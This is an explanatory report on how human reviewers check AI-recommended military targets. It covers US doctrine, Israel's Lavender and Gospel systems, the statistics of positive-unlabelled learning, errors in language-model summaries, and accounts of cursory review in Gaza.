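# Human review of AI-generated military targets when the underlying data cannot be checked

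## What does a human reviewer do in a targeting process?

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack and how. For a long time, analysts studied photographs, read reports and listened to intercepted calls, then made the case to a commander for striking a building or person. Over the past decade, several armed forces have given part of that work to software that sorts surveillance data in bulk and recommends targets. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavender, which ranks people by the threat they seem to pose, and the American Maven Smart System.

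Armed forces that use software to generate targets answer their critics by pointing to the person who approves each attack. The value of that approval depends on what the person could examine first. An officer might approve a target after spending an hour on the intercepts and images behind it, or after glancing at a name and a score, and an army could truthfully describe both as human approval.

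### One target, from collection to strike

The United States is a convenient model because much of its procedure is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general manual, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) contains the detailed rules for target files. Later editions have replaced both, and the manual lets a commander depart from it in exceptional circumstances, so it is better evidence of what staffs should do than of what they did in a given operation.

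Suppose that insurgents may be storing weapons in a building on a market street. The commander has already issued guidance on which kinds of target matter and how to identify them. Drone footage of men carrying crates, an intercepted call and an informant's tip then come in. This is raw intelligence, meaning that no analyst has yet judged whether it is accurate. Any of it could be wrong, and the men in the footage could be grocers.

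An analyst who thinks a building fits the guidance nominates it as a possible target and opens an electronic target folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the folder to state what the building does, why it matters to the enemy, what civilian objects stand nearby, which sources support the description, and when the folder was last updated. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the evidence that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Writing this down should expose a nomination based only on a hunch, and anyone who later doubts the nomination can go back to the listed sources.

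The next step is vetting, in which analysts from intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency check whether the folder describes the building correctly. This step is the most likely to reveal that the cache is a shop, but it is optional. Under the 2018 manual, the commander requests vetting for targets that are at high risk of being mischaracterised or that may be used by civilians as well as fighters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The agencies' findings clarify how uncertain the intelligence is but do not bind the commander, and the person who orders the strike still bears its risk.

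In validation, a board or similar body decides whether an attack on the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Its members can catch a military target that is still off limits, or one whose destruction would achieve nothing. They are less able to catch a false description. If the target folder describes a grocer's shop as a weapons cache, the board may correctly decide that a weapons cache is a lawful target and send the shop on to the next stage. The law of war separately requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but it helps only if somebody has entered the place on it.

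Planners then match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to people and property around it. The manual forbids basing a decision on the numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the proposal goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Before the commander decides, staff condense each folder into a much shorter target brief, and planners present a draft list of targets in order of priority, with their reasoning. The commander approves, rejects or changes the list. At this stage the commander can weigh one target against another and refuse a strike whose harm would outweigh its usefulness, but is poorly placed to discover that an informant lied.

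During the mission, planners and crews confirm that the target is where the folder places it and that striking it still makes sense. They may notice that a crowd has gathered or that the crates have gone. Afterwards, assessors estimate the damage, judge how the weapon performed, look for civilian harm and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings come too late for the people in the building, but could improve the next folder. The findings can also mislead, because a strike on the wrong shop can still count as a success on a measure of physical damage. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, observes in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that a munition can hit its coordinates perfectly while the intelligence behind them is flawed.

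"Reviewer" is shorthand here for anyone who accepts or rejects a nomination before it goes to a commander; no one in this sequence holds that title. In the American model, the job is split among analysts who vet nominations, a board that validates them, and lawyers who advise. When an army says that a human reviewed a target, it matters which of these people it means, because they look for different mistakes.

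### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The building on the market street is a deliberate target. Staff knew of it in advance, had time to build a folder, and could either schedule the strike or hold it ready until the right moment. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a moving missile launcher or a wanted commander who has just used his phone. Fecteau recalls the Iraqi Scud launchers of 1991, whose crews fired and drove off before American forces could strike them.

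For these targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing its identity and exact position, and tracking means keeping it in view. The "target" step covers validation, the choice of weapon and the decision to attack. On paper, the standard of diligence is the same as for deliberate targets, but staff may know less about the target when they strike it. Under the manual, a target is fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient to meet the operational and legal requirements. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew can go from detection to attack with much less coordination and approval. For a few especially urgent targets, the commander accepts a higher risk in advance.

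The folder on a deliberate target is extensive but may be years old. A reviewer of a dynamic target has recent images but almost no folder, and may lose the target by asking for more time.

### Software that recommends and weapons that select

The term "military AI" often covers two kinds of machine. A decision support system informs or recommends a decision but does not itself release a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s and includes Lavender among them. An autonomous weapon, by the paper's definition, can select and attack targets with no human input at the time. Such weapons are also decades old, and the paper's examples include the Israeli Harpy, a missile that homes in on radars.

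The line between autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets is sometimes unclear. Ukrainian firms, for example, sell modules that let a drone finish an attack its operator began, even after jamming has cut the link between them. The two still raise different concerns. With an autonomous weapon, people mostly ask whether it will reliably hit the right target. With a system that recommends targets, Wood and colleagues also worry that an officer can hand over the morally serious part of the decision while still formally making it.

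Three phrases describe the person's role in an attack. A human is *in the loop* when an attack cannot proceed until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. A human is *out of the loop* when, once the system is running, nobody approves the particular target or can call off the attack. Recommendation software usually has a human in the loop. This may well be the safest arrangement, but a person with the power to refuse an attack may still have no grounds on which to refuse it.

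### Why a reviewer may be unable to check the inputs

Sometimes a reviewer cannot check the underlying data because there is too much of it. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. A soldier at a checkpoint can compare a suspect's photograph with the match that the software returns, but he cannot look through all the other images to see whether somebody else looks more like the suspect.

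Reviewers can run out of time even when they have little material to check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, discusses claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That would be an average of at least one target every 86 seconds. This rate gives a sense of how many targets needed review, but not of how long each review took, since many people work in parallel and staff may have prepared many of the target folders long before.

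In other cases the reviewer's screen does not show the inputs. The company Primer markets software that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it into English and reduces it to bullet points. Someone who sees only the bullet points cannot hear a joke or an odd turn of phrase, and Wood and colleagues warn that a poorly trained system could flag a harmless local expression as suspect. The recording may still exist on a server, but a reviewer who cannot open it or does not understand Russian cannot use it to check the summary.

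Some inputs would not help a reviewer even if they were on the screen. According to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, Lavender combines patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and changes of address into a score for each person. A reviewer who opened the phone records would see times and numbers, but no single row that identifies anyone as a fighter. Older decision support systems used decision trees written by an expert, and a patient reader could at least follow the branches. A system that learns from data stores the patterns it finds as numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasoning.

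Finally, the inputs may be few, visible and legible, but nobody may have checked that they are true or still true. The 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff standards required staff in deliberate planning to revalidate target graphics, the annotated images that mark out a facility, only every five years unless another rule or operational need called for it sooner. In a crisis, staff had to revalidate them as quickly as possible before operations began. A building can change hands many times in five years. RUSI attribute the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to what appears to be faulty historical data. Fecteau also thinks outdated intelligence was the likely cause, and writes that people had validated the strike with satellite imagery and intelligence reviews.

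These obstacles often occur together, but they need different remedies. More staff would ease the problems of volume and time, and a better interface would show what the current one leaves out. Neither would correct a false record, so a reviewer with enough time and full access would still read it carefully and believe it.

### Commanders relied on unread intelligence before AI

Commanders were approving strikes without reading the raw intelligence before AI was used in targeting. Under the 2018 manual, a commander approves strikes based on briefs that summarize target folders, which in turn summarize other people's reports. Generals in earlier wars also trusted analysts to listen to the phone calls for them. If approval counted only when the approver had read the raw intelligence, hardly any commander in a large air campaign would ever have validly approved a strike.

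Current software does not run the whole targeting process. RUSI describes Maven as a platform with many tools, each of which assists with or performs a particular task, and rejects the picture of an algorithm that turns raw data into a finished, approved target.

When analysts make the intermediate judgments, a commander who doubts a folder can telephone the analyst who wrote it. She can explain which report persuaded her and admit that the informant has been wrong before. When software produces a score instead, the commander can't find out what it was based on unless a designer has built in a way to trace it. Software mistakes can also spread further, because a bad rule in a shared system can spoil every nomination it touches and not just one analyst's folders. But analysts get tired and take shortcuts. RUSI considers the Minab strike a human failure of diligence, though it thinks AI tools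 almost certainly played some part in preparing it.

AI tools may also make the later checks on a target less independent. RUSI lists fusing intelligence, identifying objects and people, estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of a strike among the tasks of Maven's tools. In the older process, different people with different habits and sources did much of that work, and one of them might notice another's error. If the same platform now supplies the nomination, the estimate of harm and the assessment afterwards, a reviewer may be checking the platform's output against other output from the same platform. Fecteau, who insists that humans remain in charge of American targeting, sees a related danger that operators increasingly validate the model's logic when they should be challenging it independently.

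## How does raw data become a recommended target?

Public accounts describe two main designs for software that recommends targets. One scores people by how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. The other searches images and records for buildings, vehicles and other objects, and ranks them by how likely they are to be military. Both reduce a large amount of raw intelligence to something a person can read in a minute. Armies want that brevity, but the software often drops details that would expose a mistake.

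### Scoring people

Most of what outsiders know about how Lavender might score people comes from a lecture, a book and six anonymous officers.

An officer whom the press named only as Colonel Yoav ran data science and AI at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). At Tel Aviv University in February 2023, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by starting from a list of people Israeli intelligence had already incriminated. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. He also said the unit's AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza.

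The book *The Human-Machine Team* came out in 2021 under the initials Y.S. According to Reason (2025), its author was Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024. Sariel explains how to build a "targets machine" and compares it to the software that suggests friends on Facebook. Engineers first collect data on a population, such as phone contacts, pictures and social media connections. They then choose features, which are facts about a person that a model can compare with the same facts about everyone else. Sariel recommends combining a few strong features from classified data with hundreds or thousands of weak ones, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a member of Hezbollah, getting a new phone every few months or changing address often. Plenty of innocent people do these things, so the model depends on finding many such features in the same person.

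The engineers also train the model on targets they already know are real. It learns which features are more common among those targets than elsewhere, and looks for those features in the rest of the population. The engineers then test it on data it has not seen. "Usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough," Sariel writes, without defining a match. His example is Lebanon, where the machine would look for hidden rocket launchers as well as suspicious people, and he never names Lavender. The book is therefore better evidence of the commander's thinking than of the systems his unit built.

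In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the officers said that the system rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, and that anyone rated above a threshold becomes a potential target. People choose the threshold. Colonel Yoav had told his audience, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer, called B. in the article, said that on days when his colleagues ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. He said the number of people marked peaked at 37,000 but changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that broader definitions included police officers and civil defence staff.

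The IDF (2024) rejects this account. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people whom the army may attack. Under its rules, a person's presence in the database is not enough to identify him as a target. The IDF does not mention scores. Colonel Yoav's lecture is good evidence that Unit 8200 had some tool that ranked people and applied a threshold, since he had no reason to invent one. The claims that this tool was Lavender and that officers used it this way after October 2023 rest largely on the anonymous testimony.

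### The Human Rights Watch analysis

Human Rights Watch (2024) compared the lecture and the book with press reports and concluded that the tool in the lecture used positive-unlabelled learning, a way of training a model when some members of a group are known and everyone else's status is unknown. It believes this tool was either Lavender or another system with the same underlying technology. It also thinks the Gospel, the Israeli system for buildings and other structures, probably works this way, though it had less information about that system.

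Human Rights Watch could not establish which data raise a person's score in Lavender, and it took its examples of such data from Sariel's book. It confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with the function reported for "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place. It could not confirm any other technical details. It sent the military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer when it published in September.

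The inference about the technique is reasonable, because an army with a list of known militants and a large population of people whose status is unknown has the kind of data for which statisticians developed positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch goes further and says the process relies to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork", because so many of the data points are unconfirmed. That conclusion is slightly hasty, since the method can work well in medicine or advertising. Whether it works on a population at war depends on assumptions that can be stated exactly.

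### Positive-unlabelled learning

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of both kinds, such as patients who have diabetes and patients who don't. In positive-unlabelled learning, only some of the positive examples are labelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) illustrates this with medical records, which list diagnosed illnesses. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Similarly, a man who is not on an army's list of militants may be a civilian or an unidentified militant. Human Rights Watch describes the unlabelled data as "negative", which obscures the possibility that some of the people in it are militants.

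The simplest approach is to train the model to predict who is on the list. Write *x* for a person's features. The model then estimates P(labelled given *x*), the probability that someone with those features has a label. This is lower than the probability that he is a member, because some members are not on the list. If *c* is the share of members who are labelled, the standard correction is:

P(member given *x*) = P(labelled given *x*) / *c*

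Suppose that 20% of the people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on the list. If the list contains a quarter of all members, *c* is 0.25 and the probability that someone with this pattern is a member is 80%. If it contains half of them, the probability is 40%. The data alone cannot show which is right. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a missing label could mean that members are rare or that the labellers have found few of them. It adds that the usual methods for estimating *c* assume the labellers missed as many members as possible. Using these methods on a population under surveillance would mean assuming more hidden militants and giving everyone a higher score.

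A wrong value of *c* changes what a threshold means, though it leaves the ranking unchanged because the formula divides every score by the same number. An officer who sets the threshold at 80 may believe that four in five of the people above it are militants when the true figure is two in five.

The correction also assumes that the labelled members are a random sample of all members, but intelligence agencies do not choose whom to watch at random. B. told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so its list probably contained too many commanders. Suppose that half the people who live like commanders are members, as are 90% of those who live like foot soldiers. If an army has listed 60% of the members in the first group and 5% of the members in the second, its list includes 30% of everyone in the first group but only 4.5% of everyone in the second.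 A model trained on this list would rank the first group far above the second, although a person in the first group is five times as likely to be a civilian. Bekker and Davis explain that engineers can correct for such a bias if they understand how the labels came about. For an army, that would mean recording why each name went on the list.

Finally, the method assumes that every label is right. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) expresses this assumption as a zero probability that a non-member has a label.

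### When civil defence workers are on the list

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that its training data included civil defence workers, who fight fires and dig people out of rubble. The source said this made the system more likely to select other civilians by mistake.

In this example, an army has listed a quarter of a group's members, so *c* is 0.25. Five hundred people in a town have a pattern of calls and movements typical of fighters. Another 400 phone many people after an air strike, travel at night and belong to large group chats, a pattern typical of rescuers. They include ambulance drivers, hospital porters and civil defence workers. Nobody else in the town is a member.

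| | Fighter pattern | Rescuer pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People with the pattern | 500 | 400 |
| Actual members among them | 400 | 20 |
| Members correctly on the list | 100 | 5 |
| Score with a correct list | 80% | 5% |
| Civil defence workers wrongly on the list | 0 | 75 |
| Score with the flawed list | 80% | 80% |

With the correct list, 5 of the 400 people in the rescuer pattern have a label. That is 1.25%, and dividing by 0.25 gives 5%, the true share of members. The 75 false labels raise the total to 80 out of 400, or 20%, and the same division, also calculated correctly, gives 80%.

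Suppose officers set the threshold at 70. With the correct list, the system marks 500 people, of whom 400 are members, a precision of 80%. With the flawed list, it marks 900 people, of whom 420 are members, a precision of 47%. Of the 480 people wrongly marked, 305 are rescuers or people like them who were never on any list. A real model uses far more features and would spread the error less evenly, but it would still learn to treat rescuers' behavior as suspicious.

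A reviewer would have trouble noticing that civil defence workers had been mislabelled as members. If she opens an ambulance driver's file, she finds a high score and frequent calls to several "known members", who are in fact the mislabelled workers. The calls seem to confirm the score, but only because of the same false labels that produced it. Testing the model on names held back from the training list would not reveal the error either, because every civil defence worker it flagged would count as a success.

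If the training data used a broad definition of who counts as a member, the system would reproduce it. One of +972 Magazine's sources asked whether the term covers a man who helps Hamas without pay, or one who has left it. Human Rights Watch says Israel has also banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". New manual checks could reveal the problem, but only if the checkers used a stricter definition.

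### What a score leaves out

Some errors occur before the model scores anyone. Surveillance often follows a phone, so identifying the target depends on an assumption about who is carrying it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. A reviewer who knew the target's voice might notice the change by listening to a recent call, but not from a screen that showed only the registered name. +972 Magazine's sources also described wrong matches between people with the same name and nickname. A birth date or photograph might expose that mistake if the system had kept and displayed both people's details.

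War also changes what features indicate. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones often change numbers or devices in an emergency, and that the fighting had displaced virtually everyone in Gaza. If a model learned in peacetime that militants often change phones and addresses, it could mistake a family fleeing bombing for militants. A reviewer could recognise the reason for those changes only by seeing the features behind the score of 83.

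The list of known members can also leave out how sure the analyst was about each person. An analyst may have been certain that one man commanded a rocket squad and only half convinced that another cooked for it. If both are listed simply as members, the model treats them alike, and nobody later in the process learns of the analyst's doubt. The threshold then reduces each person's score to a yes or a no. Unless the screen shows the score and that day's threshold, a reviewer can't tell someone who barely passed a lowered threshold from someone who scored far above it.

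### Finding and ranking objects

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is the usual example of software that recommends objects. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, describes it as a tool for profiling fixed targets such as buildings. The IDF says it combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. Under IDF rules, the analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, including its sources, and an authorised officer must approve the result. These checks would be a real safeguard if the analyst could understand the sources and had time to read them, but the IDF does not describe what appears on the analyst's screen.

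RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes in broad terms how data is cleaned and combined before an analyst searches it. It warns that biases from the people who made and trained the model can narrow the intelligence available later. The details of Habsora are secret, but the example of the building on the market street, with its men carrying crates, can illustrate how a system of this general kind works.

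**Detection.** Image software scans the drone footage, draws boxes around objects it recognises, and gives each a label and a confidence score. It might label the crates "ammunition box, 0.83". Later stages may receive only the label, without the footage from the minutes before and after, which might show a grocer's van driving up. A reviewer who can play the video has a fair chance of spotting this mistake, because recognising a delivery takes no special training. Sariel himself mentions that engineers training a model may find that it gives picture patterns too much weight.

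The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, warns that facial recognition is more likely to produce false matches when lighting is poor, people are moving or the camera is at an awkward angle, as is often the case in Gaza. A reviewer can compare the camera image with the matching database photo, but the software chose that photo because the faces look similar, so they will probably look alike to her even if they belong to different men.

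**Fusion.** The system now places the crates, an intercepted call and an informant's tip on the same map. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the IDF said that the more effectively it can compile pieces of information, "the more accurate the process is". That is true when the pieces are independent and concern the same target. Suppose three reports about the building each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. If all three repeat the same informant, the chance is still 20%, and a reviewer who sees only "three sources" on the screen can't tell which case applies.

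Fusion can also make locations look more exact than they are. A phone company may know only that a phone is somewhere within reach of certain masts. When the system shows that phone as a dot on a map, the dot may fall on a particular house. A reviewer could see the uncertainty if the map showed a wide circle instead. Human Rights Watch considers neither mast data nor a phone's GPS data accurate enough by itself for a precision attack.

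Old records create a similar false precision. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be Israeli operational data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used it. If planners relied on such figures to estimate civilian harm, they would have needed to see the date of each figure to know how unreliable it was.

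The system must next match records that describe the same person or place. This is hard in any language, and harder when clerks have spelled Arabic names several ways in English or Hebrew. If the software is too strict, it treats one man as two and misses a connection, and if it is too lenient, it merges two men, so that a fighter's phone calls appear in a grocer's file. The merged file may look more convincing than either of the originals because it contains more evidence. To discover the mistake, a reviewer would have to see which records the software joined and why, but many displays show a single profile, with one birth date chosen from the two.

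### Summaries written by language models

Some systems add a language model, which produces text by predicting likely words, to summarise the material and rank the candidates. Unit 8200 has been developing its own language model, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The IDF did not answer the newspaper's questions about how the unit keeps such models from worsening inaccuracies and biases.

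Suppose the file on the market street contains an informant's remark that the crates might hold rifles and a call in which the shopkeeper complains about a late delivery of tinned tomatoes. A language model might summarize this as "Sources indicate weapons storage at the site." That summary presents a guess as a finding, turns one source into several, and omits the shopkeeper's call. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) lists such errors, including contradicting the source, adding unsupported claims, and presenting speculation as certainty. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns of omissions when armed forces use these models for strategic decisions. A reviewer who can open the sources may catch an invented claim by looking it up, but an omission leaves her no sentence to check.

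A model can summarise a text by selecting sentences from it or by paraphrasing it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on invented content, finds that paraphrase is more prone to false information. Paraphrase also makes a summary short and pleasant to read. If the original call was in Arabic, the translation may introduce an error, which the summary will then repeat in fluent English. As with Primer's summaries of Russian speech, a reviewer could find the error only by listening to the recording.

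*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small trial in which Microsoft's Copilot summarised a military handbook and a mission report well. However, its answers sometimes changed for no apparent reason, so two reviewers could read different accounts of the same file. A handbook is also an easy test, because its author has already decided which information is true.

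Models cope much less well with the disagreements in intelligence files. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which language models sorted reports, searched for further material and drafted assessments of hackers. They produced usable structured drafts in the first two tasks, but none wrote a complex assessment good enough for analysts to accept. The models struggled to distinguish groups with similar methods and to express how confident a reader should be. Telling a fighter from a rescuer with similar habits requires the same skills.

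*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on military decisions and gave them conflicting reports. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, the decision quality of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the rest. The exact figures may not carry over to a targeting system, because the benchmark scores decisions rather than summaries and covers models available in early 2026. Ignoring such conflicts would be especially harmful in a targeting system, because a reviewer who doesn't know that two reports disagree has no reason to ask for either.

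None of this research measures errors in a working targeting system. The 2026 survey also found no paper that tested whether intelligence prepared with AI leads to better decisions.

The last step, ranking, also removes information about how strong the evidence is. The top-ranked building is the strongest candidate on that day's list, but all the candidates may be weak. If the screen shows only the order, the reviewer cannot tell whether the evidence for the top candidate is good or just better than the evidence for the others.

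Errors can also affect later nominations. If an army adds approved nominations to its list of known examples, a wrongly approved shop will make the model more likely to nominate similar shops. RUSI found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting its model during operations. Colonel Yoav said his unit updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 fighting, but an update can add new names without removing wrong ones.

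## What did reviewers check in Gaza?

Before October 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer who proposed killing a member of Hamas in his home first had to build a case against him. The six intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in 2024 called this "incrimination". An officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior figure in the military wing, found his address and phone numbers, and established when he was at home. The army reserved these attacks for senior commanders, so the list had only a few dozen names and staff could check each man individually.

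The army had similar rules for its "target bank", a store of vetted people and places. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. In the NZ Herald reprint, three of them say analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

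After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army wanted to find far more people to target. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews, describes an order that the high command issued at 1 p.m. that day. The order let mid-ranking officers attack the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The air force used up much of the target bank within days, and five officers said that many intelligence staff were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

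### The general approval

The army now needed the names of tens of thousands of junior fighters, whom it had not routinely tracked, and it turned to Lavender. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the system had been only an aid until then. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff took a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and checked them by hand. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases.

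Based on that result, the sources said, the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. From then on, nobody had to find out why the system had marked a man or look at the raw intelligence about him. The army estimated that about one name in ten was wrong, but the sample did not show which ones. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that this error rate comes from the officers' account, not an independent audit.

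The only remaining identity check for junior targets was whether the target was a man. The senior officer called B. said he checked this by listening to a voice. The sources said that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice suggested that the machine had made a mistake. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an estimate of the harm to civilians. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He and his colleagues had checked more at first, but they stopped the extra checks when the system seemed to be right most of the time.

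When officers lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, they added people the system rated as less likely to be militants. The published testimony mentions no stricter check for these people.

It is unclear how long this lasted. An officer called E. said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than about two weeks at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other sources say that the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one says that it began tracking everyone on them a few weeks after that. E. may have misremembered, or the army may have bombed many junior fighters before it approved the lists. The number of people who died after a 20-second check depends partly on these dates, and nobody has published that number.

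### A man with somebody else's phone

Suppose a Hamas member sells his phone to a taxi driver and the number stays the same. The number has a history of calls to other members, so Lavender gives the driver a high score. The reviewer plays a recent call, hears a man asking a customer for directions, and approves the name. He has followed the procedure, but the check only rules out women, and most of the people the system is likely to mistake for fighters are men. If the driver's wife had answered, the check might have saved the family, but the reviewer still would not have learned that the phone had changed hands.

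The check can also fail when Lavender has marked the right person but someone else has his phone. If a fighter gives his phone to his brother, as B. said often happened, software that follows the phone will lead the air force to the brother's house. The check would miss the error because the brother also has a man's voice, and a more accurate score would not help because Lavender had scored the fighter correctly. One source said that Lavender also marked some minors, and the check would not reliably protect them, because a boy of sixteen can sound like a man.

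To catch these mistakes, the reviewer would have had to compare the voice with an older recording of the fighter, or listen for something that only a member would say. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his involvement in Hamas's military wing. That test could miss a careful fighter, but it would almost certainly have kept the taxi driver from being confirmed as a militant. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough.

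### Checks in other units

At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit, which probably explains why the published accounts differ. In the NZ Herald text, two people say the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier says some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration. Another person says that at certain times the target only had to be male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime but objected that the army "then sometimes cut all the work".

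The same report says vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. B.'s 20 seconds is well below that range, but he was describing one step in vetting junior men, while the range covers recommendations from both Lavender and the Gospel. Neither figure is a good average for the whole army.

The soldier also described a check that could have saved the taxi driver. The army obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A driver who was not in the database would probably not match. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that a match could not show whether the man was still an active member. Even a correct match would confirm only that the army had found the man on its list, and he might have left Hamas years ago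 or been listed by an analyst by mistake.

### When an officer opened the file

The Associated Press investigated the army's use of American technology in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, February 2025). Its sources said that the profile a reviewer opens lists intercepted calls, with the time and the names and numbers of those on the line. The reviewer has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or read a translated transcript. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew.

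In another case, an officer opened the underlying file and found that the targeting system had treated a list of high school students as potential militants. An extract from the Associated Press report, posted on the website AI for Less Suffering, describes a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic that was attached to several people's profiles and held at least 1,000 names from an exam list. Anyone who could read the title would have had good reason to doubt that these were fighters. The 20-second check would have missed the error, because many of the students were presumably male.

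This is the best example in the public record of a reviewer adding something, and it didn't take great expertise or a long investigation. But it is one officer's account of one file, which happened to contain an obvious clue. The call records of a man who had bought a used phone would have looked much more convincing.

### Finding the house and counting the people in it

The army also had to decide where to bomb people. Its surveillance systems linked them to family homes, and tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person entered the home. +972 Magazine's sources said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there. At first, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking programs, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said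 they later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to add. One recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

An alert that was correct when issued can be out of date by the time of the strike. The sources said officers did not always verify in real time that the target was in the house, and several times bombed a house he had already left. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the estimate of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was and who was with him. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women.

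The most careful officers counted the people in a building by hacking the target's phone to hear who was nearby, or by tracing the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that they often lacked the time or resources for this, especially when the targets were junior fighters early in the war. Officers instead routinely used a simple model, in which the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. Kingsley's account suggests that the 620-block data Human Rights Watch found on the army's evacuation website was used for these estimates.

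Suppose that phone use in a sector has fallen to a fifth of its prewar level. The model estimates that a fifth of the residents remain, so a block of flats that once housed 40 people now counts as holding eight, well under the limit of 20. But families often crowd together in wartime, and if relatives from other districts have moved in, the block may hold 45. Power cuts make the estimate worse because the model counts residents whose phones are dead as having left. A soldier in the NZ Herald text, whose unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a similar formula, pointed out that children often have no phone. His software showed a green light if the estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and the case could then go to a commander.

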